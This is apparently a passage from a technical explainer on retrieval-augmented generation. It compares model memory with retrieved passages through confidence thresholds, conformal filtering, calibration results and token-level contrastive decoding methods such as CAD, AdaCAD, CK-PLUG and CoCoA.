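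As a model's memory improves, retrieved text has to be more accurate to justify relying on it alone. In 2023, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. By August 2025, the best GPT-5 models had an error rate of 3.7% on the same benchmark without browsing, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The graders differed, so the improvement is approximate. If a model's memory is right 96% of the time about people with Wikipedia pages, using only retrieved text will raise precision only if the retrieved claims are right more than 96% of the time.

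Better memory doesn't help with recent or private facts, and search doesn't guarantee a current answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), open models gave outdated answers to sports questions 20.2% of the time when they relied on search-result snippets alone, compared with 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened.

A model with a good memory does not necessarily fall back on it when search fails. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested models on older questions after removing every document that supported the answer. Without search, six models found the right answer in at least one of four attempts on 26.1% of questions. With search that lacked the supporting documents, they did so on only 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, which had remembered the most, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

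### Conditions that favour each policy

Strict grounding is best for private documents, recent events and obscure subjects, if the retrieved text is accurate and covers the question. It is also best when someone has to check or defend every claim, even on subjects the model knows well. Some researchers go further and remove facts from the pretraining data so that the model has less to recall.

Using retrieved passages first and the model's memory as a fallback works well for stable, well-documented subjects where retrieval is patchy. A student who asks for an overview of the French Revolution gains more from a complete answer than from one limited to five passages, particularly if the complete answer marks which claims have no source. Using memory first makes sense when the passages are probably less reliable than the model, such as when the facts are settled and the search tool is poor.

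The harm caused by errors matters as well. If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, a recalled claim is worth including only if it has more than a 90% chance of being true. The threshold can be much lower for a pub quiz question than for a dosage calculation. The same assistant may receive both kinds of question, so a fixed policy will often be wrong for one of them. Some systems instead decide question by question, for example based on how popular the subject is.

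## How can a confidence threshold decide when memory is used?

A system can decide case by case whether to use memory by estimating how reliable a source or claim is and comparing that estimate with a cut-off, called a confidence threshold. The threshold can apply to a whole question, so that the model either answers from memory or reads retrieved passages, or to each claim in an answer separately. Some decoding methods weigh memory against retrieved passages at every token. How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the estimate is, and a language model's own confidence is often a poor estimate of reliability.

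### Thresholds for whole questions

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing between memory and retrieval by popularity. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 types of facts, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. They measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. GPT-3 answered about 34% of the questions correctly from memory and 41% with one retrieved passage. The passage helped most with obscure subjects, while memory did equally well or better for popular ones.

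One rule is to retrieve a passage if the subject's popularity, measured by page views, falls below a threshold, and otherwise to answer from memory. The threshold is set separately for each type of fact, at the value that gave the highest accuracy on practice questions. A single threshold would work badly because popularity predicts what models remember much better for some types of fact than for others. Models remembered the directors of popular films far more often than those of obscure films, but popularity made little difference for questions about countries, where models can often guess the answer from a name.

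The best version, in which GPT-3 wrote its own background passage before answering from memory, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. The rule also halved the cost of using GPT-3, since many questions no longer needed a passage. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little because they stored so few facts that the best thresholds sent nearly every question to retrieval.

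However, popularity does not measure the quality of the retrieved passage. GPT-3 answered 10% of the questions correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. For those questions, the top passage contained the answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall. A threshold can therefore also be based on the passages, so that the model answers from memory if they seem unhelpful.

Kim and Lee (2024), in *RE-RAG*, trained a small model to do this. It reads a question and a passage and predicts "true" if the passage is relevant or "false" if it isn't. Its confidence in the passage is

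c = p(true) / [p(true) + p(false)],

where p is the probability it gives to each word. Nobody had to label passages as relevant for the training. The small model learned instead from which passages made a second model more likely to produce the correct answer. If the best passage for a question has a confidence below 0.7, the system ignores all the passages and answers from memory.

The table shows how many percentage points this fallback added to the share of exactly correct answers. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and TriviaQA contains quiz questions.

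| Answers with passages | Answers from memory | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.0 | +1.0 |

The largest gain, 2.4 points, came partly from the fallback's use of Llama 3 70B in place of the much smaller 8B version. When the same model answered both ways, the fallback added at most 1.2 points on TriviaQA and nothing on Natural Questions.

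The models remember more of the answers to TriviaQA than to Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 70B scored 75.1% from memory and 75.5% with passages, so it risked little by switching to memory. On Natural Questions, it scored 41.3% from memory and 50.8% with passages. The threshold tests whether the passages are poor but not whether memory is any better, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that a system also needs to detect whether the model knows the answer. The relevance estimates were also rough, and in a separate test, more than half of the passage sets the small model rejected contained the answer.

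PAIRS, a system by Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), uses agreement between two answers instead of a numerical threshold to decide whether to rely on the model's memory. The model answers the question directly, then writes a passage on the subject and answers again using that passage. If the two answers agree, the system accepts them and skips retrieval. If they differ, it searches once with the question and once with the passage, and keeps the documents that best match both.

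With Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets, PAIRS searched for 75.5% of the questions and gave exactly correct answers to 35.0% of all questions, compared with 33.7% for ordinary RAG. The gain came from better searching, since a version of PAIRS that used the improved search for every question scored 35.6%. Skipping a quarter of the searches saved time but slightly lowered accuracy.

The two answers can also agree and be wrong, because both come from the same weights and a model that has memorised something false may well repeat it. Chen and colleagues suspected that numbers were especially risky, but searching whenever an agreed answer contained one raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. In other cases, searching would have introduced an error. For a question comparing the birth dates of the film director Ava DuVernay and a man named Am Rong, the model knew both dates, but ordinary RAG answered wrongly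 after finding a passage that gave only DuVernay's.

### How much can choosing a source gain?

A confidence threshold can't do better than a perfect switch, which would pick the right source whenever either one gives the correct answer. In the GPT-3 experiment, the model answered 24% of the questions correctly both from memory and with the passage, another 10% only from memory, and another 17% only with the passage. A perfect switch would have scored 51%, ten percentage points more than retrieving every time.

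Sometimes a confidence threshold can barely improve accuracy, because memory rarely succeeds where retrieval fails. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,860 questions about scientific and encyclopedic documents. Each model was right from memory and wrong with retrieval on only 5 to 14 questions. Choosing perfectly between the two would have raised accuracy by at most half a percentage point compared with always using retrieval.

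They also built a real switch for Llama 3.1 8B, which compared confidence in the two sources and declined to answer if both were low. On the scientific documents, it answered 81% of the questions and got 72.5% of those right. Using retrieval for every question got 80.6% right. The switch lost accuracy because it used memory for some questions that retrieval would have answered correctly.

These conditions strongly favour retrieval, since a language model wrote each question from a passage that contained the answer. Lee and colleagues don't claim that switching is useless elsewhere. They advise measuring the gain from a perfect switch before building a real one, which seems sensible for any company with a few hundred test questions.

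### From questions to claims

The claims in a long answer usually vary widely in reliability. For example, a model's confidence may be high for an actor's films but low for her date of birth. Applying a threshold to each claim makes it possible to keep the films and drop the date, whereas a threshold for the whole question accepts or rejects both together.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five sets of questions that call for long answers, which the models answered from memory. Without a confidence threshold, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 out of 100 on VeriScore's F1@K. A version that could refuse whole questions averaged only 30.2, because every refusal scored zero. A version that judged each part of its reasoning separately averaged 69.1.

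To build this last version, Luo and colleagues collected the model's reasoning on thousands of questions and checked the claims in each step against search results. A step counted as reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to remove or soften content from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model trained on the results and learned to label its own steps as reliable or unreliable before writing an answer from the reliable ones.

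### Factuality-Controlled Generation

The person asking may also want to choose how strict the model should be. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to accept a target with each request, such as 90% of claims true. They call the method Factuality-Controlled Generation. It builds its training examples in five steps:

1. Mistral writes a biography with no target, and GPT-4 splits it into claims.
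2. Mistral reads each claim on its own, followed by "Is this statement True or False?" Its confidence in the claim is the probability it gives to "True", divided by the total for "True" and "False".
3. A program removes the least confident claim, then the next, until a check against Wikipedia finds that the remaining claims meet the target.
4. GPT-4 merges those claims into a paragraph, keeping Mistral's wording where it can.
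5. The program repeats this for targets from 10% to 100%, and Mistral trains on the finished biographies with the target written in each request.

After training, Mistral writes to the target directly, with no splitting or filtering. The method uses no retrieval, so every claim comes from memory.

The target applies to the answer as a whole, so a biography with nine true claims and one false one meets a target of 80%, even if the model's confidence in the false claim was very low. The stopping point in step 3 also depends on Wikipedia, so the confidence level it corresponds to varies between biographies. Mistral has to learn from these examples how much to leave out, without access to Wikipedia.

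The test used biographies of 183 other people. The table shows the percentage that met each target.

| Method | Target 0.8 | Target 0.9 | Target 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the request | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Target in the request, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Target in the request, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Asking the untrained model for more reliable claims didn't help. Training helped, but even at its best the trained model missed the target more than three times out of four.

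The trained model also met the strictest target more often than the two easier ones. A biography with no false claims also meets a target of 0.9, so at least 23.6% of the biographies written for a target of 1.0 would have passed at 0.9, compared with only 12.6% of those written for 0.9. Someone who wants 90% of the claims to be true is therefore more likely to get that by asking for 100%. Average precision rose with the target, so the model had learned to respond to it, but most biographies at every target still failed to meet it.

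Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model gives more information than the untrained one at the same level of precision, though they describe the gap as small. They give two definitions of informativeness: the number of supported claims relative to the length of the text, and the total number of claims, true or false. Counting false claims matters less than usual here, because two answers with the same precision and the same number of claims also have the same number of true claims.

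### Conformal filtering

Another way to set a threshold is to choose an acceptable error rate, then use test questions to find the cut-off that keeps errors at or below that rate. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied it to agentic RAG, in which the model decides whether to search again before answering.

The model runs up to three searches, writes an answer, and splits it into claims. The system then scores each claim against each passage by multiplying the passage's similarity to the search query that found it by the passage's similarity to the claim. Each claim keeps its highest score, and the system deletes any claim that scores below the threshold.

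To set the threshold, Rehman and Yeh took 30 questions with answers whose claims a model had already checked. For each answer, they noted the highest score of any unsupported claim, since a threshold above that score would have removed every unsupported claim in the answer. They sorted these 30 scores from lowest to highest and took the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of questions, α is the acceptable error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 80%, k is 25. For 95% it is 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the whole set, and a single odd claim can decide it.

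The table shows GPT-6 Luna's results on 60 questions from each of two datasets. The figures are percentages, averaged over 100 random splits of the questions into one set for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Kept claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 100 | 100 | 76.4 |
| Natural Questions | 80 | 79.3 | 63.0 | 86.8 |
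| Natural Questions | 90 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 17.2 | 10.7 | 90.2 |
| TriviaQA | None | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
| TriviaQA | 80 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| TriviaQA | 90 | 74.4 | 69.7 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA | 95 | 51.2 | 43.2 | 96.6 |

On Natural Questions, the 80% target removed over a third of the claims and raised precision by about 10 points. Raising the target to 95% removed most of the remaining claims and added only 3 more points. Across both models and all three datasets in the study, the 95% target kept 11% to 43% of the claims and left 17% to 60% of the answers non-empty.

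The targets are weaker guarantees than they appear, because an answer counts as a success if it contains no unsupported claim, so every empty answer counts. On Natural Questions at the 95% target, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were successes, but 83% of all its answers were empty. Of the answers that still had claims, 89% were fully supported. GPT-6 Luna also checked whether the claims in its own answers were supported, so it may have missed some errors.

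Much like strict grounding, this filter removes recalled claims that are true but appear in none of the passages, because they get low scores. The procedure for setting the threshold would work with any score, including one for how reliable a recalled claim is. The number of claims kept would then depend on how well that score separates true claims from false ones.

### Where should the cut-off be?

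Even if a program could calculate exactly how likely each recalled claim was to be true, it would still need a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on which measure the program is meant to raise.

Suppose an answer has T claims, of which S are true, so its precision P is S/T. Adding a claim with a chance q of being true raises the expected precision exactly when q is greater than P. The same rule applies to recalled claims as a group.

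F1@K sets a lower bar. While the answer has fewer than K true claims, recall is S / K, and the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (K + T).

With the new claim, its expected value is 2(S + q) / (K + T + 1), which is higher exactly when

q > S / (K + T) = F1@K / 2.

F1@K is at most 1, so this cut-off is at most 0.5. Until an answer reaches K true claims, any claim that is more likely true than false raises the expected score. Once it reaches K, recall can't rise further, and the cut-off goes back to P.

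In the running example, the strictly grounded biography has 10 claims, 8 of them true, and K = 20. On average, adding a claim raises precision if its chance of being true is above a cut-off of 0.80, and raises F1@K if that chance is above 0.27. The recalled claims about the obscure subject were right half the time, so adding them lowered precision but raised F1@K. Those about the famous subject were right 90% of the time, so adding them raised both.

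Using a confidence threshold to keep only some of the ten recalled claims could improve the obscure biography. The table compares a good selection of four claims with a poor selection of four.

| Obscure subject | Claims (T) | True (S) | P | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grounding | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Plus four recalled claims, all true | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Plus four recalled claims, two true | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
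| Plus all ten recalled claims | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If all four are true, the answer scores better than strict grounding and unrestricted memory on both measures. If only two are true, the threshold has done no better than picking claims at random. Precision is then lower than under strict grounding, and F1@K is lower than under unrestricted memory.

The cut-off also changes as the answer grows. After four true additions, it is 0.86 for precision and 0.35 for F1@K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual practice of computing F1@K for each response and then averaging, so the best cut-off differs between answers even within a single benchmark.

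Neither measure accounts for how much harm a false claim does. A cut-off of 0.27 means accepting up to 2.75 false claims for every true one, which would be far too many in advice about medicines. The cut-off also depends on K, and for the same biography it would be 0.40 with K = 10. Anyone who tunes a system to raise F1@K is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how many false claims to accept.

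A developer can set the confidence threshold explicitly through the training reward. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of 1 for each true claim, minus 0.6 for every claim, true or false. A claim with probability q of being true adds q − 0.6 to the reward on average, so including it increases the expected reward only if q is above 0.6.

### When the confidence is wrong

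All of this assumes that a claim with a confidence of 0.8 is true about 80% of the time. Such a match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and Lee and colleagues found very little of it in the score that is easiest to obtain. As a model writes, it gives each token a probability. Their score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the n tokens of an answer:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

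When Llama 3.1 8B used its memory to answer the 2,860 questions about documents, its average confidence was 0.648, but only 7.3% of its answers were correct, a gap of 0.575. Even a cut-off that sounds fairly strict, such as 0.6, would accept an answer of average confidence, which would very probably be wrong.

With enough checked answers, a developer could easily fix the gap by measuring how often answers at each confidence level are correct and relabelling the scores to match. But relabelling can't change which answers score higher than others, and the scores also ranked the answers poorly. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.208, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relationship. Of the least confident tenth of answers, 1.0% were correct, compared with 24.1% of the most confident tenth.

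The most confident tenth of the answers were right 24.1% of the time, which is below both cut-offs from the biography example. If the recalled claims in that example were equally unreliable, even the most confident tenth would on average fail the lenient F1@K test. The most confident 3% of the answers were right 42.2% of the time, which would pass the F1@K test but fail the precision test. If confidence scores were relabelled to match actual accuracy, a strict threshold would therefore let in almost nothing from memory.

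These figures need some qualification. The model had very little of the relevant knowledge, so even a good score would have identified few correct answers. Lee and colleagues also found that a faulty prompt had made the model ramble on the scientific questions, which were about two fifths of the total. Correcting the prompt reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on those questions from 0.686 to 0.487, but the chance that a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one also fell, from 0.649 to 0.602, where 0.5 would be guesswork. Lee and colleagues also note that the score measures how likely the model was to choose the words in its answer, and was not meant to estimate whether the answer was true.

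### Checking claims from memory

A model can also judge a claim after writing it, as Mistral did in step 2 of Factuality-Controlled Generation. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of doing this on nine sets of claims. The measure was again the chance that a method ranks a random true claim above a random false one, here as a percentage. The table gives averages over three small models, except in the last row.

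| Method | Correct ranking (%) |
|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's wording | 68.8 |
| Asking the model for a verdict | 72.0 |
| INTRA, which reads the model's activations | 73.3 |
| Asking the model for a verdict, with search results | 77.5 |
| Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict, without search | 84.0 |

INTRA, Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method, takes the activations from a model's middle layers as it processes a claim. A simple classifier for each layer estimates whether the claim is true, and a final formula combines the estimates. They trained INTRA on claims about PopQA subjects, and it also worked fairly well on other kinds of claims. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 77.7%, the same as the version with search results, and took about a twentieth of the computing time.

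So a model's memory contains more information about whether a claim is true than the probability of the claim's wording shows. But at 73.3%, the method still ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. The probability of the wording also failed on the most obscure subjects, where a threshold is most needed. GPT-4.1's large lead suggests that larger models are better at checking claims from memory, and current models may do better still.

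Training can improve a model's confidence scores too, but the gains are uneven. Liu and Wang first trained their model to write a confidence score beside each claim, using examples whose scores another model had corrected. They then rewarded it for true claims. They separated these stages because a model rewarded for both at once tends to become highly confident about everything. When answering a question, the finished model drops any claim whose score is below a chosen threshold and shows the scores beside the rest.

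On FactBench, a set of varied requests from real users, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the model's confidence became a slightly worse guide to which claims were true. The chance of ranking a true claim above a false one fell from 0.691 to 0.676, and the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.124 to 0.189.

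### Thresholds in long answers with retrieved text

The most useful test for RAG would give a model passages, let it add recalled claims that pass a threshold, and report both precision and the number of true claims at several settings. Direct tests like this are hard to find. Gong and colleagues vary the target and Liu and Wang use a threshold, but neither study gives the model passages. Rehman and Yeh use passages, but their questions have short answers and their score penalises anything the passages don't contain. Luo and colleagues use F1@K, which combines precision with the number of true claims. They report that their method also works with RAG, but their main results are for answers from memory.

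Results from models answering from memory alone may not carry over to models given a passage, or the reverse. Tao and colleagues found that models recall much less when the input includes a passage. A threshold can only select from claims the model has already produced, so it has few recalled claims to work with in such an answer, however accurately it filters them.

One solution is to have the model write down what it remembers before it sees any passages, as PAIRS does for short answers. The system can then score those claims before adding the passages to the input. This order also matters for the scores, because a model that tends to adopt a false statement from a passage will probably also rate that statement as true after reading the passage.

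## How do decoding methods weigh the two sources token by token?

A decoding method chooses each token of an answer from the model's predictions. It can compare predictions made with and without the retrieved text, and so rely on a passage for one word and on the model's memory for the next, usually with no extra training. The original method of this kind treats the passages as correct, and it can make a model reject a true token that both sources favour. Later methods adjust how much weight they give the passages, and some can move an answer towards memory. Most use the model's confidence to estimate reliability.

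### Next-token probabilities

Before writing a token, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to these probabilities.

At each step, a program can run the model twice on the same question and partly written answer, once with the retrieved passages and once without them. Each possible next token then has a probability p_without, which comes from the model's memory alone, and a probability p_with, which draws on both memory and the passages. Choosing tokens by comparing these probabilities is called contrastive decoding.

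### Context-aware decoding and how it fails

The version for supplied text comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*. They had given the model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and it still answered "Two" when asked how many the country had won. Their method, context-aware decoding or CAD, computes

softmax[(1 + a) × logits with the text − a × logits without it],

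where a sets the strength and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, each token's score is

p_with × (p_with / p_without)^a.

The fraction is above 1 for tokens that the text makes more likely and below 1 for the rest, so "three" gains and "two" loses.

Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for summaries and a = 1 for knowledge conflicts. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in each Natural Questions passage with a wrong one. LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. On the unaltered passages, CAD raised LLaMA 30B's score from 23.8% to 34.0% but lowered that of the instruction-trained model FLAN-T5 11B from 85.5% to 82.5%.

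CAD treats any change the passage causes in the model's predictions as an improvement, but not every change is one. Suppose a model is about to write an actress's birth year, which it can reliably produce from its parameters alone. The passage gives that year but also mentions the year of her first film, which lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only two tokens are possible.

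| Token | With passage | Without passage | Ratio | Score at a = 1 | Probability under CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True year | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 14% |
| False year | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 2.03 | 86% |

CAD picks the false year even though both predictions favour the true one. The true year was already likely from memory, without the passage, so its ratio is low, which lowers its score. Even a weak contrast causes the error in this example, because the false year wins at any strength above about 0.10. This may partly explain why CAD increased misreadings in the FaithfulRAG experiments.

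### AdaCAD: a strength that depends on disagreement

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, measured how much CAD harms answers when the passage already agrees with the model's memory. They altered each passage to contain the answer Llama 3 70B had given from memory. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage.

| Decoding | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
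|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD (a = 1) | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

CAD lost 24 points when the sources agreed. In one of its stranger errors, Llama 3 70B with CAD answered a question about how many steps the CN Tower has by describing a man who had climbed them in 7 minutes and 52 seconds. CAD promotes tokens like the man's name, which was in the passage and would have been very unlikely without it.

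AdaCAD keeps the CAD formula but recalculates the strength for every token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

a = H(average of the two predictions) − average of H(with) and H(without).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

It is 0 when the model is certain of one token and 1 when it is split evenly between two.

For the birth year, the strength a is 0.85 − 0.73 = 0.12. The false year's probability falls from 86% under CAD to 51%, which is still just enough for greedy decoding to pick it. In long answers, Wang and colleagues keep the strength at 0.3 or higher, because models tend to open with generic words on which the two predictions barely differ. That minimum would raise the false year's probability to 60%.

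Across six question-answering datasets, Llama 3 70B averaged 68.7% with AdaCAD, 66.5% with greedy decoding and 55.8% with CAD. The comparison is a little unfair to CAD, which used a strength of 1, a setting that suits NQ-Swap better than the other datasets. But AdaCAD still scored higher on Llama 3 8B, by 62.6% to 59.2%, when Wang and colleagues tuned CAD's strength for each of five datasets.

Because the divergence can't be negative, AdaCAD can reduce CAD's shift towards the passage to zero but can't reverse it. If a false passage leads the model to a wrong answer under ordinary decoding, neither method will restore the answer stored in its parameters.

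### CK-PLUG: a dial between the sources

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, built a method that can push in either direction. CK-PLUG first checks whether the passage has made the model less certain about the next token:

Confidence Gain = H(without) − H(with).

If the gain is zero or positive, decoding continues as normal. If it is negative, CK-PLUG treats the token as a possible conflict and scores the candidates by

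α × log p_without + (1 − α) × log(p_with / p_without),

where α is a dial from 0 (passage) to 1 (memory).

In the birth-year example, the passage raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.99, so the gain is −0.52 and the dial takes effect. At α = 0 the false year gets 88%, slightly worse than under CAD. At α = 1 the true year gets 90%, the same as from memory alone. An automatic setting uses the uncertainty of the two predictions,

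α = H(with) / [H(with) + H(without)],

which is 0.68 here and gives the true year 70%.

At α = 0.5, the middle of the range, tokens keep the order they have in ordinary decoding because p_without cancels out of the formula. At α = 1/3, the order is the same as under CAD with a = 1. *Parameters vs. Context* reports results that fit this. Among Llama 3 8B's answers that matched either source on altered Natural Questions passages, 43.5% came from memory with ordinary decoding and 42.1% at α = 0.5. The share was 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1.

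When Bi and colleagues removed the conflict check and applied the formula to every token at α = 0, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that contained either the passage's answer or the memorised one dropped from 82.4% to 53.8%. Using the check and the automatic setting raised accuracy with real retrieved passages from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on HotpotQA.

Confidence Gain detects a conflict only when a retrieved passage makes the model less certain, and a convincing false passage may not do that. Suppose the model assigns the true answer a probability of 0.60 from memory, and a fluent false passage then raises the probability of the wrong answer to 0.95. Entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.29, so the gain is positive and CK-PLUG does not correct the false answer, even when set to rely fully on memory. In experiments by Sun, Bai and Dredze, plausible contradictions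 also misled GPT-5.2 more than other kinds did.

### CoCoA: blending by confidence

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, replaced the contrast with a blend. Each token's score is

p_without^(1 − λ) × p_with^λ,

with λ between 0 and 1. A blend can't produce CAD's failure, because when both predictions favour the same token, every value of λ favours it too.

To set λ, CoCoA combines three signals: the lead m of the most probable token over the runner-up when the passage is present, the Rényi divergence D (another measure of how far the two predictions differ), and the Confidence Gain, G. With the published settings, and leaving out a negligible constant, the formula simplifies to

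λ = σ(5 ln m − D − G),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the birth year, m is only 0.10, so λ is almost zero and the true year gets 90%.

The formula doesn't fit the paper's description or its results. Khandelwal and colleagues write that more conflict should move λ towards the passage, but D and G have minus signs in the formula, so more conflict moves λ towards memory. Even with a lead of 0.9 and both conflict signals at zero, λ is only 0.37, so the blend would favour memory nearly all the time. Yet on NQ-Swap, Llama 3 70B gave the passage's answer 88.3% of the time with CoCoA, compared with 55.7% for greedy decoding and 81.3% for CAD. A blend that relies on the passage no more than ordinary decoding does should not give the passage's answer more often. The code that produced the results probably uses a different formula from the printed one.

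Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) is a simpler blend that gives each source less weight as its entropy rises. The table compares all these rules on the birth-year example.

| Rule | Probability of the true year |
|---|---|
| Memory alone | 90% |
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 55% |
| CAD, a = 0.5 | 31% |
| CAD, a = 1 | 14% |
| AdaCAD | 49% |
| CK-PLUG, α = 0 | 12% |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | 70% |
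| ACD | 83% |
| CoCoA, as printed | 90% |

This ranking holds only if the model's memory is right. If we swap the labels so that the model is confidently wrong about the year, CAD gives the true year a probability of 86%, while CoCoA gives it 10%. All the formulas use only the model's probabilities, which Lee, Sung and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether recalled answers are right.

### Intent-guided decoding: truth mode and strict mode

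The user's instructions may help determine which source to trust when the probabilities don't make it clear. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) sets the prior probability that the passage is the source to follow according to what the user wants. The prior is 0.9 in strict mode, where the user wants the passage's answer, and 0.3 in truth mode, where the user wants the correct answer and has warned that passages may mislead.

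Their method, intent-guided decoding, compares the user's own prompt with a prompt to follow the most relevant snippet of the passage and three prompts to answer from memory. It then works in two stages:

1. If the answers from memory agree with each other but differ from the snippet's answer, the method may return the memorised answer at once. The memory prompts must favour it by at least three to one, and the user's prompt must not favour the snippet's answer.
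2. Otherwise the method writes the answer token by token, scoring each token by p_user × (p_snippet / p_memory)^λ.

λ favours the passage when positive and memory when negative. Its sign depends on the mode and on which prediction is more confident, and its size depends on how much the two predictions differ. In the birth-year example, if the snippet prompt and the user's prompt give the same probabilities, λ stays close to zero and the true year's probability stays at 55%.

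Jin and colleagues tested five models on three datasets with correct passages and three with false ones. The table shows Qwen3-32B's average percentage accuracy. In strict mode with false passages, the passage's false answer counts as correct.

| Mode | Passages | Ordinary RAG | Intent-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Correct | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Truth | False | 17.3 | 65.7 |
| Strict | Correct | 84.3 | 82.1 |
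| Strict | False | 81.7 | 86.4 |

Although the ordinary RAG prompt in truth mode also told the model to be sceptical of the passages, accuracy with false passages was only 17.3%. Qwen3-32B got 70.3% of the same questions right from memory alone. The new method closed most of that gap, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the passages were correct.

Half the datasets had false passages, far more than most search tools return. For Qwen3-32B, the gain outweighs the loss if more than about 5% of questions come with false passages like these. For the other four models, the break-even point is between 9% and 15%. The break-even point would be higher for questions the models know less well, because they would have less correct memory to recover.

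The method also depends on a steady signal from memory. On Qwen2.5-14B, using one memory prompt instead of three lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 54.5% when the passages were false. Removing the token-by-token stage instead lowered it to 52.8%.

### Accept or Repair: keeping answers the passage supports

For users who do want the passage's answer, *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids CAD's damage to answers that were already right by not applying contrastive decoding to them. The model first answers normally, and that answer stands if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, the model answers once without the passage, to show what it remembers, and then tries up to twice more with contrastive decoding. The system returns the first of these attempts whose words are in the passage, but rejects any that repeats the remembered answer when the passage favours a different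 one.

The table averages results over six models. "Altered" passages support a false answer, and scores measure agreement with the passage. The last column is the number of tokens processed relative to normal sampling.

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
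| CAD with a strict prompt | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept or Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

On ordinary passages, CAD turned 12.2% of the correct first answers into errors, while Accept or Repair did so with 4 out of 24,639. The word check is crude, but it was better than the model's confidence at finding answers that came from memory. On NQ-Swap, it flagged 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original fact, compared with 54–55% when using the model's confidence or its check of its own answer.

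Much of the benefit comes from checking and retrying rather than from contrastive decoding. Normal sampling averaged 67.5 over both kinds of passage, and the full method averaged 74.9. When Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive attempts with new answers to a strict prompt, the average was 71.9, which kept about three fifths of the gain. This simpler version is also practical for commercial models, which often don't reveal their token probabilities.

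A high score on altered passages means the model repeated the passage's false answer. In one test, the passage dated Irish independence to 1971, the model answered 1922, and the system "repaired" this to 1971. The method enforces strict grounding, so its users need passages good enough to justify that.

### Grounded Decoding: the documents without the question

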